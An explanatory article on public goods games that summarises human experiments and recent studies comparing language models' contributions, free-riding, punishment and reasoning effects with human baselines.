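# Large language models in public goods games: contributions and free-riding

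## How does a public goods game work, and how do people play it?

A public goods game is an economic experiment played in a small group. Each member receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pool, choosing privately and at the same time as the others. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most when everyone contributes everything, but each member can earn more by contributing nothing. Economists often call the game the voluntary contribution mechanism. They use it to study how people pay for public goods such as clean air, a shared fishing ground or national defence, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Since 2023, researchers have also run the game with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and compared their choices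 with people's.

### Payoffs

The money a player receives at the start of a round is the endowment, and the part that goes into the pool is the contribution. The multiplier is the factor by which the pool grows before the experimenter shares it out. In the linear version of the game, the usual one, a player's earnings for a round are:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) ÷ group size

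With *e* for the endowment, *x* for a contribution, *m* for the multiplier and *n* for the group size, player *i* earns

πᵢ = e − xᵢ + (m/n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The fraction m/n is the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), the amount each member gets back from one token in the pool, regardless of who contributed it.

Moving one token from your own pocket to the pool costs you 1 and returns m/n, so your earnings change by m/n − 1. If the MPCR (m/n) is below 1, you lose the same amount whatever the others do, because their contributions enter the formula as a separate sum. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns you the most whatever the other players do. But the group turns each contributed token into m tokens, so it gains whenever the multiplier is above 1. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2021) combine these conditions in *Reciprocity or community* and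 conclude that the game is a dilemma only when the multiplier is between 1 and the group size. If the multiplier is below 1, the pool loses money and everyone should keep their tokens, and if it is above the group size, self-interest is enough to make everyone contribute.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) had students in Zurich play in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, which makes the MPCR 0.4. If each player gives either everything or nothing, there are five possible outcomes, from no one contributing to all four contributing.

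| Players giving all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Free-riding means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute. A player who switches from giving 20 tokens to giving nothing always gains 12 and makes each of the other three lose 8. If all four players give nothing for this reason, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if everyone had given 20.

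### What people contribute

In a typical laboratory session, as Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson describe it, people play anonymously in groups of three to five for at least ten rounds. After each round the players learn what their group contributed, and at the end they collect their earnings in cash. In most experiments the computer reshuffles the groups every round, so each round is effectively a one-shot game. Less often, the same players stay together, which makes it a repeated game.

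If players cared only about their own earnings, they would contribute nothing, but people contribute substantial amounts, at least at first. Ledyard's survey of the early experiments, *Public Goods* (1993), found that groups usually gave 40% to 60% of what they could. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports a similar human average of about 50% in single-round games.

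Contributions then fall over repeated rounds, as two experiments in Ledyard's survey show. In an experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984), participants gave 51% of their tokens in the first round and 37% in the tenth. The drop was steeper in James Andreoni's 1988 experiment, where members of five-person groups that stayed together gave an average of 24.1 of their 50 tokens in the first round and 5.8 in the tenth.

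Researchers studying language models tend to want a single average for human contributions. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups, and Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives the resulting mean as 37.7% of the endowment. That average combines early and late rounds, and high and low returns, so it is a poor benchmark for first-round choices, when people contribute close to half their endowment.

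People also contribute much more when the return is higher. When Isaac, Walker and Thomas set the marginal per capita return (MPCR) at 0.3, groups of four contributed 19% on average, compared with 57% at 0.75. Across both group sizes in the experiment, contributions barely fell at the higher return, from 60% in the first round to 57% in the last, but dropped from 43% to 17% at the lower return. The dominant-strategy argument doesn't explain these differences, because it implies zero contributions at either return.

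Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, used the MPCR to test an old conjecture that large groups free-ride more. Groups of ten contributed less than groups of four when the larger size reduced each member's return, but the difference disappeared when the return was held constant. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, studied groups of 40 and 100. By Ledyard's account, contributions in these groups did not change significantly when the MPCR was cut from 0.75 to 0.3, and dropped only when it reached 0.03.

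Zelmer's pooled analysis confirms that a higher MPCR raises contributions. It also finds that communication, fixed groups and a positive description of the task raise contributions, while unequal endowments and previous experience of the game lower them.

Most of these players were students at Western universities. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson cite one-round experiments in small-scale societies where the mean contribution ranged from 22% among self-sufficient family farmers to 65% in close-knit groups that customarily pool food. A human baseline, the published human result with which a model's play is compared, depends on who played and what return they got on contributions.

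### Why contributions decline

In Andreoni's experiment, contributions recovered when the game restarted. This suggests that contributions don't fall only because people begin confused and slowly learn that giving nothing pays, since people who had learned this should not have needed to learn it again.

The best-supported explanation is conditional cooperation, meaning that people contribute more when others contribute more and less when others contribute less. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this directly by asking each participant to state in advance how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. The answers affected how much participants were paid. Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

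Fischbacher and Gächter repeated the measurement with 140 students, then had the same people play ten rounds in reshuffled groups, asking them each round what they expected the others to give. They classified 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free-riders, meaning they entered zero for all 21 possible averages. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. Contributions fell in all six sessions, and in nearly every round people gave less than they expected others to give.

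Contributions fall mostly because people match each other imperfectly, giving slightly less than others did. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone aims to give 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. A group that starts at 10 tokens each then gives 8, 6.4, about 5, and little more than 1 by the tenth round, even though no one is a free-rider. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, which used the preferences and beliefs they had measured, imperfect matching was also enough to reduce cooperation, with or without committed free-riders. The mix of types seems fairly stable across studies. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2018 meta-study by Thöni and Volk that found 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free-riders.

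Players who respond to a free-rider by withholding their own contributions also hurt the members who gave. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players target individuals instead. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could pay to reduce another player's earnings. They did so, and punished more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. Purely self-interested players would never punish, because it costs them money and brings no material benefit, so the threat of punishment would deter no one and contributions would stay at zero. In the experiments, contributions rose sharply when punishment was available, and the usual decline slowed or reversed.

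Even without punishment, the decline is partly a result of averaging across groups. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) ran the game with 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages. Fixed, anonymous groups of five played ten rounds. Each player received 12 lempiras per round and the pool was doubled, so the MPCR was again 0.4. Participants earned between $3.75 and $11.09 per session, a substantial amount in an area where people earn about $2 a day.

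The mean contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. After the third round, contributions separated into a low cluster and a high one. The number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number giving all 12 lempiras hardly changed. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than the norm early on were very likely to finish with high contributions, and groups without such a start tended to settle at low ones, so few groups were close to the average of 6. Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that a person's contribution shifts almost one for one with what groupmates gave in the previous round, which would explain why good and bad starts persist. Most of the variation that the researchers could not otherwise explain was between individuals, so the split should not be read as one between cooperative and uncooperative villages.

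### Known and unknown endings

In theory, whether players know which round is the last matters a great deal. Suppose a fixed group knows that it will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, no one can reward or punish a choice later, so a self-interested player gives nothing, as in a one-shot game. Everyone can foresee this in round nine, and nothing done in round nine can change round ten, so there is no reason to give in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round eight and every earlier round. Isaac and colleagues describe the outcome, zero contributions in every round, as the only equilibrium of the finite game when all players have full information and care only about earnings.

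When players don't know which round will be the last, they can't reason backward from it. In the earlier example of four players with 20 tokens each, let *p* be the probability that another round follows each one. Suppose everyone contributes everything until somebody holds back, after which nobody contributes again. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything earns 44 tokens instead of 32, a gain of 12, but then earns 20 instead of 32 in every later round, a loss of 12 each time. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so a player gains overall by holding back only if *p* is below one half. When another round is more likely than not, even wholly selfish players can sustain full contribution if each expects the others to follow the same rule. They can also get stuck at zero contributions, because that is an equilibrium too.

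People do not follow backward induction closely. Isaac, Walker and Thomas told participants there would be exactly ten rounds and still recorded contributions of 37% in the tenth. The prisoner's dilemma is a related two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Affonso puts human cooperation in a known final round of that game at 10% to 20%.

Ledyard discusses one way selfishness could explain early giving. A selfish player who suspects that some of the others are not selfish may contribute at first to keep them giving, then stop near the end. If this were the main reason for early giving, fixed groups should contribute more than reshuffled ones, where players have no lasting partners to encourage. The evidence is mixed, as Andreoni found that reshuffled players gave more in every round, whereas fixed groups gave more in Zelmer's pooled data.

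### How a language model becomes a player

The experimenter has to describe the game to a language model in text. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which tells the model it is one of four players who each have $20 a round to put towards a water-cleaning project. Every player receives 50% of the total contributions, so the MPCR is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. The prompt includes one worked example and says there will be three rounds. The model must answer with a single number in double square brackets, so that a program can extract it. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a later collection of behavioural tests, uses nearly the same wording. This wording is not neutral, because a clean-water project and a reminder that everyone benefits are the kind of framing that can raise contributions in people.

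In a repeated game, the prompt must also include the history of play, because the model retains nothing between requests. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, three of them public goods games with different MPCRs. Each prompt contained the rules, a round-by-round record of earlier choices and payoffs, and a question asking for the next move. The prompts also stated the total number of rounds, which gave the model the information needed for backward induction, and used neutral letters instead of loaded words such as "cooperate".

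The other players can be different models, simple programmed strategies or copies of the same model, which is called self-play. Each copy gets its own prompt, containing only the information the rules allow. Because a model's answers vary from one request to the next, researchers run the same game many times and average the results. Affonso ran each pairing of the 16 mostly smaller models five times but ran the nine frontier models only once per condition, so the estimates for individual frontier models are less precise. Repeated runs of one model also differ from a sample of people. In self-play, all the players share one set of learned tendencies and differ only through chance and the history of the game, whereas a human group may well contain a free-rider and two or three conditional cooperators.

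The model also doesn't get paid, and its tokens are only numbers in a text. It is hard to say how much this matters, since the form of payment has sometimes made little difference in human experiments. Isaac and colleagues rewarded most of their participants with course credit and, Ledyard reports, got contribution patterns much like those for cash. But those students could still improve their grades by free-riding, and the model gains nothing comparable.

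## Do language models contribute as people do?

Many language models, like people, give roughly half of their endowment at the start of a public goods game. Over repeated rounds, people give less, whereas most of the small models in the studies below keep giving the same amount or give more.

### Three human experiments in a single round

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar and colleagues repeated three human experiments with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Copies of the model played single-round games in groups of three or four, with a multiplier of 1.6.

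In a 2014 study, people gave 60% of their endowment when the experimenters called the game the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when they called the same game the "Taxation Game". GPT-4o-mini gave significantly more than 60% under the first name and less than 40% under the second, so the name affected its contributions in the same direction as people's, but too strongly.

The simulation made a bigger error on the effect of making contributions visible. A review of 71 human studies found that people give about 6 percentage points more when they can see what others give. In the simulation the difference was about 25 points, from 35% to 60%, with only five games in each condition. Part of the excess may arise because the simulated players took turns, so later players in the visible version saw earlier contributions before choosing.

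In the experiment on unequal endowments, players had $20, $50 or $80. People with $80 gave less when their groupmates were poorer than when everyone had $80, while people with less money hardly changed how much they gave. GPT-4o-mini followed the same pattern. With $80 it gave 63% in equal groups and 44% in unequal ones, a drop of borderline significance (p = 0.065, two-sided). The changes at $20 and $50 were small and not statistically significant.

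### Ten rounds of play

Single-round games can't show whether models reproduce the decline in contributions over time. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this decline using SILICA, a set of five simulated experiments, each paired with published human results. The study covered twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging in size from about 4 to 32 billion parameters (learned numbers). In the public goods game, four copies of the same model played ten rounds with 20 points each and an MPCR of 0.4. Bin Tareaf ran the game 30 times per model, except for one model that completed only one run and is excluded from the comparison.

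Bin Tareaf compared models with people using an equivalence test, which requires evidence that two figures are close. Under an ordinary significance test, a noisy experiment can seem to match people simply because it fails to detect a difference. To pass the equivalence test, the whole 90% confidence interval for a model's average contribution had to lie within 10 percentage points of the human figure, which was 50% of the endowment in round one and 15% in round ten. Bin Tareaf posted the margin publicly about three hours before the first run, so the results could not have influenced it.

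| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | Matches people in round 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | no |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | no |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | no |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | yes |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% | yes |
| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% | yes |
| Phi3-mini | 53% | 79% | yes |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% | yes |
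| Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 97% | yes |

Eight of the eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three stayed flat, and only Qwen3-32B declined. Qwen3-32B started at 15%, which is where people finish, so no model both started and declined as people do.

Even the first-round match is weak evidence of human-like play. Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B gave 50% with almost no variation between runs, and half is an obvious number to pick. The test also compares only averages, which are the same for a group in which everyone gives 10 points and a group with one free-rider, two people who give 10 and one who gives all 20.

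The software does not prevent a decline. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that follows a conditional-cooperation rule, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7% of the endowment, much as people's do. Another program, which learns to repeat choices that earned high payoffs, fell by only 3 percentage points. These results fit the view that people's contributions fall mainly because of how they respond to each other, and suggest that language models lack this response or have a different version of it.

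Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reached a similar result with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo ran each size with and without training to follow instructions, at five temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) and two levels of numerical precision, and with a neutral, cooperative or competitive description of the game. In each of the 360 combinations, 24 groups of four played ten rounds, again with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. Teo compared the models' choices round by round with those of 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who had played the same game.

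The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 tokens over the whole game. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The few combinations that declined all used the 3-billion-parameter model with the competitive description, and the steepest fell by 0.63 tokens a round.

Training to follow instructions raised first-round contributions more than any other setting. This training is part of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Binz and colleagues' *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found, across a large collection of behavioural experiments, that post-training makes models match human behaviour less closely. But instruction training can't be the main reason contributions didn't decline over the rounds, because they also didn't decline in Teo's models without it.

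### Do models play at a fixed level?

Teo's explanation draws on level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. A level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. People can revise their expectations as a game goes on. Teo proposes that a language model instead retrieves a level of play that its training has linked to that type of game, then sticks to it without updating its beliefs or reasoning backward from the last round.

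The evidence against backward induction is fairly direct. Teo added "This is the final round" to the prompt, and the 32-billion-parameter model still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature. People usually give somewhat less in a known last round.

The same model did respond to whether the game had a fixed length. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one than when the prompt announced ten rounds. Smaller models did not make this distinction. Teo concludes that the large model has learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation but does not work out what a particular round implies. That is a reasonable reading, but the test can't rule out that the model gives a fair share out of habit, which would also make it ignore the final round.

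The claim that models don't update their beliefs has less support. Teo asked models how much they would give if each of the others gave a stated amount. For every extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for human conditional cooperators. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. So the largest model reacts to others when prompted to, but Teo argues that it fails to do so from round to round.

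But contributions do not have to decline when players react to each other. If everyone gives 5 tokens plus 60% of the others' average contribution in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will rise to 11, then 11.6, and eventually level off at about 12.5. Whether contributions rise or fall depends on the fixed amount (here 5 tokens) as well as the slope (here 60%), and Teo reports only the slope. A more direct test would ask models what they expect the others to give as the game proceeds. Teo's appendix includes a prompt that does this, but the paper gives no results from it.

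### Adding punishment

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants and found that the option to punish consistently raised contributions. Because punishment costs money, its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction.

In Bin Tareaf's version, a player could spend 1 point to remove 3 from another player. Final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

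Some of these models already gave almost everything without punishment, so punishment could not raise their contributions much. Teo's models had more room to increase, giving between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens in the last round without punishment. Adding punishment lowered their contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens.

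One possible reason is that the models punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes Teo tested, players who contributed more received more punishment, which gives them no incentive to continue. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, as people usually do, but its contributions did not rise either. Teo treats the targeting result as tentative because it changed with both model size and wording. The program that read the models' answers also counted unreadable ones as zero punishment.

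### Sensitivity to wording

Bin Tareaf changed the prompts in two ways. Some changes presented the same information differently, for example by putting a player's description in a table instead of a sentence or reordering the available actions. These changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Others altered the content, for example by describing the player as selfish, using moral language or changing the group size, and they changed behaviour in 56 of 111. Both counts combine the public goods game with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players try to agree on a name, so they aren't rates for the public goods game alone.

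Models can reasonably behave differently when given different information. Changing only the presentation affects them less often, but the effect can be very large. Putting the player's description in a table raised Qwen2.5-7B's public goods contributions by 21 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

A gap of 10 or 20 points between a model and people could therefore come from the layout of the prompt. The lack of a decline in contributions is more robust, since none of the changes in presentation produced a decline in the ten models that showed none in the standard game.

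Teo found no average effect of describing the game as cooperative or competitive, because larger models contributed less under the competitive description and smaller ones contributed more. Teo suggests that only the larger models understood the description.

### Can descriptions of real people improve the match?

Copies of one model lack the mix of types of player found in a human group. Raising the temperature makes their answers more varied, but Teo found that they still cluster around a single typical choice. Another way to add variety is to give the copies different characters.

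Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built such characters from the records of Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. One model read how 3,691 participants had played and scored each person on up to 30 traits, citing their choices as evidence. A profile might give someone 8 out of 10 for withdrawing after others behaved badly, because their contributions dropped from 18 to 4 when two groupmates gave nothing. Another model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, then played the game with these profiles in its prompts.

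Na and colleagues tested the profiles on 250 games with different participants and 40 designs that were not used to build them. They compared simulated and human groups on efficiency, the share of the possible gain from cooperation that a group achieved. On their accuracy scale, 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is how closely a second sample of people would match the first.

| Information about the player | Score |
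|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| Best set of general-purpose personas | 18.6 |
| One trait: withdrawal after bad behaviour by others | 65.5 |
| All traits found in the person's record | 62.5 |

Behavioural profiles improve prediction in unfamiliar versions of the game, and a single trait did about as well as a full profile. The improvement over no profile is clear, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for the one-trait score runs from 37.6 to 68.1.

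The best trait describes how people contribute less when others free-ride, which is the behaviour missing from the ten-round simulations. There is little reason to single out that trait, though, because several others worked about as well on the new games, including a person's usual level of contribution and a tendency to hold back while others give. When Na and colleagues changed the models that wrote or used the profiles, the selection procedure picked different traits, but the gain remained.

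The method predicts how groups turn out overall, not what a particular person will do. A simulation can match a group's total efficiency without reproducing the decline from round to round. The profiles also do not transfer reliably to other games. Profiles built from a one-shot number-choosing game lowered the public goods score to −68.0, far worse than using no profile.

### Are models repeating published experiments?

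The public goods game appears in thousands of papers and textbooks, so a model may give half because it was trained on text reporting that people do. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to a study of the naming game, in which pairs of players earn a reward for choosing the same word. Models that recall the published outcome could produce the same data as models that develop a convention themselves. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the researchers who ran the naming game study, accepts that contamination is a real concern but argues that it does not rule out genuine group dynamics.

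Recall of published experiments explains language models' first contributions in public goods games better than their later ones. The decline in people's contributions over repeated rounds is among the best-known results in the literature, so a model replaying those experiments should reproduce it, but most don't. A model could still have learned that people start by giving about half their endowment without learning the rest of the pattern.

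Sreedhar and colleagues used effects from other games to try to test whether the model was recalling published results. Players whose prompts included sentences such as "we are family" gave about 65%, and those whose prompts included sentences such as "I want to profit" gave about 30%. The researchers knew of no public goods experiment that had used these sentences, so they concluded that the model was not merely repeating published work. But the sentences are close to instructions, so a model could produce the difference by following their tone.

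In a five-round version, the contribution rate fell from 75% to 55% among players with the "Teamwork" name and rose from 30% to 45% among those with the "Taxation" name. Sreedhar and colleagues think the name lost its influence, as happens with people in another type of game. But both kinds of player were in the same groups, so they may have been adjusting to each other instead.

A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the famous result is no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf did this for the other four games in SILICA but not for public goods. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earned more, Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. That looks like a learned script about last rounds. Qwen3-32B is also the only model whose public goods contributions declined, so its decline is harder to interpret as a response to the game.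 Across the models, the ability to name the experiment from its instructions did not predict behavior.

Na and colleagues used human data that first appeared online in August 2025. Their models' training data ended in 2024, so the models can't have memorised those results. Without profiles, they did no better than an uninformed guess.

### Newer and larger models

The evidence on ten-round play comes mainly from single-author papers by Bin Tareaf and Teo, and Teo's is a working draft. Their agreement is reassuring because they used separate software and mostly different models. But neither tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters or any of the leading commercial systems.

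Language models differ too much for one answer to cover them all. Among the frontier models that Affonso tested, average cooperation across games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All four of Anthropic's models were between 69% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models were below 7%. The human average for public goods contributions is near the middle of this range, so an average over models could be close to it even if no single model was. Teo also notes that Affonso's models defected in the last round of games with a known end, unlike the small Qwen models, so the account of fixed play may not apply to larger models.

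Some newer models also respond weakly to incentives in a related game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a collective-risk dilemma, in which players contribute towards a shared target and may lose their remaining money if the group misses it. Four of the five models tested (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) gave almost the same amount whether or not the risk was high enough to make the target worth reaching. Some models skipped the last round. GPT-5.6 Luna did so mostly when the group no longer needed its contribution, whereas Qwen3-235B did so just as often when the group still needed it.

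## Do models trained to reason free-ride more?

Several early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, free-rode far more than ordinary language models of the same period. The difference is less consistent among newer models. When researchers varied the amount of reasoning in a single model, cooperation sometimes fell sharply, sometimes barely changed and in one case rose.

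### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of every round, each player joined one of two groups. The software multiplied each group's pool of contributions by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. Only members of the sanctioning group could reward or punish each other, after seeing what everyone had contributed.

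Players received another 20 tokens each round, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three. If all seven players joined the same group and contributed everything, each earned 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed or sanctioned anyone. Players saw a record of the last five rounds, but their identifying numbers changed every round, so nobody could track a particular free-rider.

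The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Trained to reason? | Mean contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctioning group | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.71 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 14.88 | 0% | 59% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.34 | 0% | 98% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.71 | 0% | 98% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.57 | 30% | 70% | 1 |
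| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.28 | 7% | 43% | 5 |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.24 | 51% | 48% | 1 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.39 | 69% | 28% | 5 |

All the ordinary models increased their contributions over time, while o1-mini's fell to zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens throughout. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort both swung between giving and holding back.

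One o1-mini player's written explanations show how it came to free-ride. It joined the sanctioning group in round one and gave 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −11. It then moved to the other group, gave nothing and wrote that free-riding would maximise its payoff. Its contributions may have collapsed as much because of the punishment as because of any theoretical argument.

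The human comparison comes from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), whose experiment Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted. People gave 18.3 tokens on average, and by the final rounds 92.9% of them were choosing the sanctioning group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not state whether the 18.3 covers everyone or only the sanctioning group. The models' averages include all players, so if the human average leaves out people who chose the other group, it is too high a benchmark. Llama's apparent match with people is therefore uncertain.

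People and models also enforced cooperation differently. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, but a punishment takes four tokens from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target. Among the models, o3-mini at high effort had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards. It earned just 36.95 tokens a round, less than its players would have earned if they had all kept their tokens and never rewarded or punished each other.

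### Was reasoning the cause?

All the reasoning models in the experiment came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The models differed in much more than reasoning, including the rest of their post-training, and any of those differences could have affected how they played. The prompts also asked every model to explain its choices, so even the ordinary models wrote out some reasoning.

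The average contribution of o3-mini rose with each increase in its reasoning effort setting, which is evidence against the claim that models trained to reason free-ride more. This evidence is weak because the high setting was run only once. In that run, 66% of contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30% were 5 or fewer. The seven players reacted to each other for 15 rounds, so their contributions aren't independent, and a second run could have ended quite differently. The same caution applies to o1-preview.

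Contributions in this game are also an imperfect measure of generosity. The MPCR falls as more players choose the group, from 0.8 with two members to 0.23 with seven. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, so contributing everything is the selfish choice. In round 14, o1-preview worked this out and planned to contribute all 20 tokens in case it was alone.

Sanctions can also make free-riding unprofitable. In a group of seven, a player who gives nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens before any sanctions, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing that player. A selfish player who expects this punishment should contribute, unless they join the other group.

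Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the multiplier by running Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini once at each of two other values, 1.2 and 2.5. Llama kept giving about 94% of its tokens. o1-mini gave an average of 3.95 tokens at 1.2 and 1.43 at 2.5, whereas people give more when the return is higher. One run at each value is too little evidence to conclude that o1-mini gives less as the return rises, but it did free-ride under several sets of payoffs. When the researchers described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, also in a single run.

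The models' explanations may help explain why they behaved differently. GPT-4o sorted them into categories and found arguments for cooperation in 91.5% of the contribution decisions by the increasingly cooperative models, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. But 84.5% of the cooperative models' explanations also mentioned maximising payoffs. Llama, for example, wrote that giving 20 tokens would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. In a group of seven, each token returns only 0.23 to the giver, so contributing lowers the giver's earnings unless it attracts enough rewards or prevents enough punishment. Some of the ordinary models' cooperation may therefore rest on a mistake that a better reasoner would avoid.

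However, a model's explanation does not reliably show why it made a choice. In one round, o1-preview wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens, then contributed 10.

### Reasoning before a single choice

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied reasoning more directly. They started from an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in which people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, though researchers still debate this.

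In Li and Shirado's version, each of four players had 100 points and chose to contribute either all or none of them. The pool doubled, which made the MPCR 0.5. Each game lasted one round, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write a set number of reasoning steps (a chain of thought) before choosing, cooperation was already much lower at five or six steps and was 33% at 15. In a separate test, GPT-4o reflected on its first answer and then responded again, which reduced cooperation by about 58%.

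The chain-of-thought trials required a structured answer format that the other trials did not, and Bin Tareaf found that layout alone can change how a model plays. Format can't explain the reflection result, though, because the answers in the reflection trials were in plain text.

In one five-step chain, GPT-4o clarified the objective, examined the consequences of contributing and then of keeping the points, compared them, and ended with a step to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o supplied the goal of self-interest itself, as the prompt did not include it. A player who cares only about its own points in a single round does best by keeping them. This single example shows how reasoning can lead to free-riding, but not how often it happens this way.

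Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers. Besides the public goods game, they used the dictator game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to someone with none.

| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Cooperation in public goods game | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
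| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Reasoning versions cooperated less in all four families, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93% of trials with extended thinking, so reasoning at length does not always lead to free-riding. DeepSeek-V3 mostly free-rode without reasoning training, though it never free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game with sanctions.

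Results from the dictator game suggest that the reasoning models are not simply selfish. Players get nothing back for giving points away in this game, yet o1 gave away 42% on average, only 8 percentage points less than GPT-4o. The gap between the two models was 76 percentage points in the public goods game. o1 may have treated the public goods game as a problem with a known strategic solution and the dictator game as a question of fair division, but Li and Shirado did not test this explanation.

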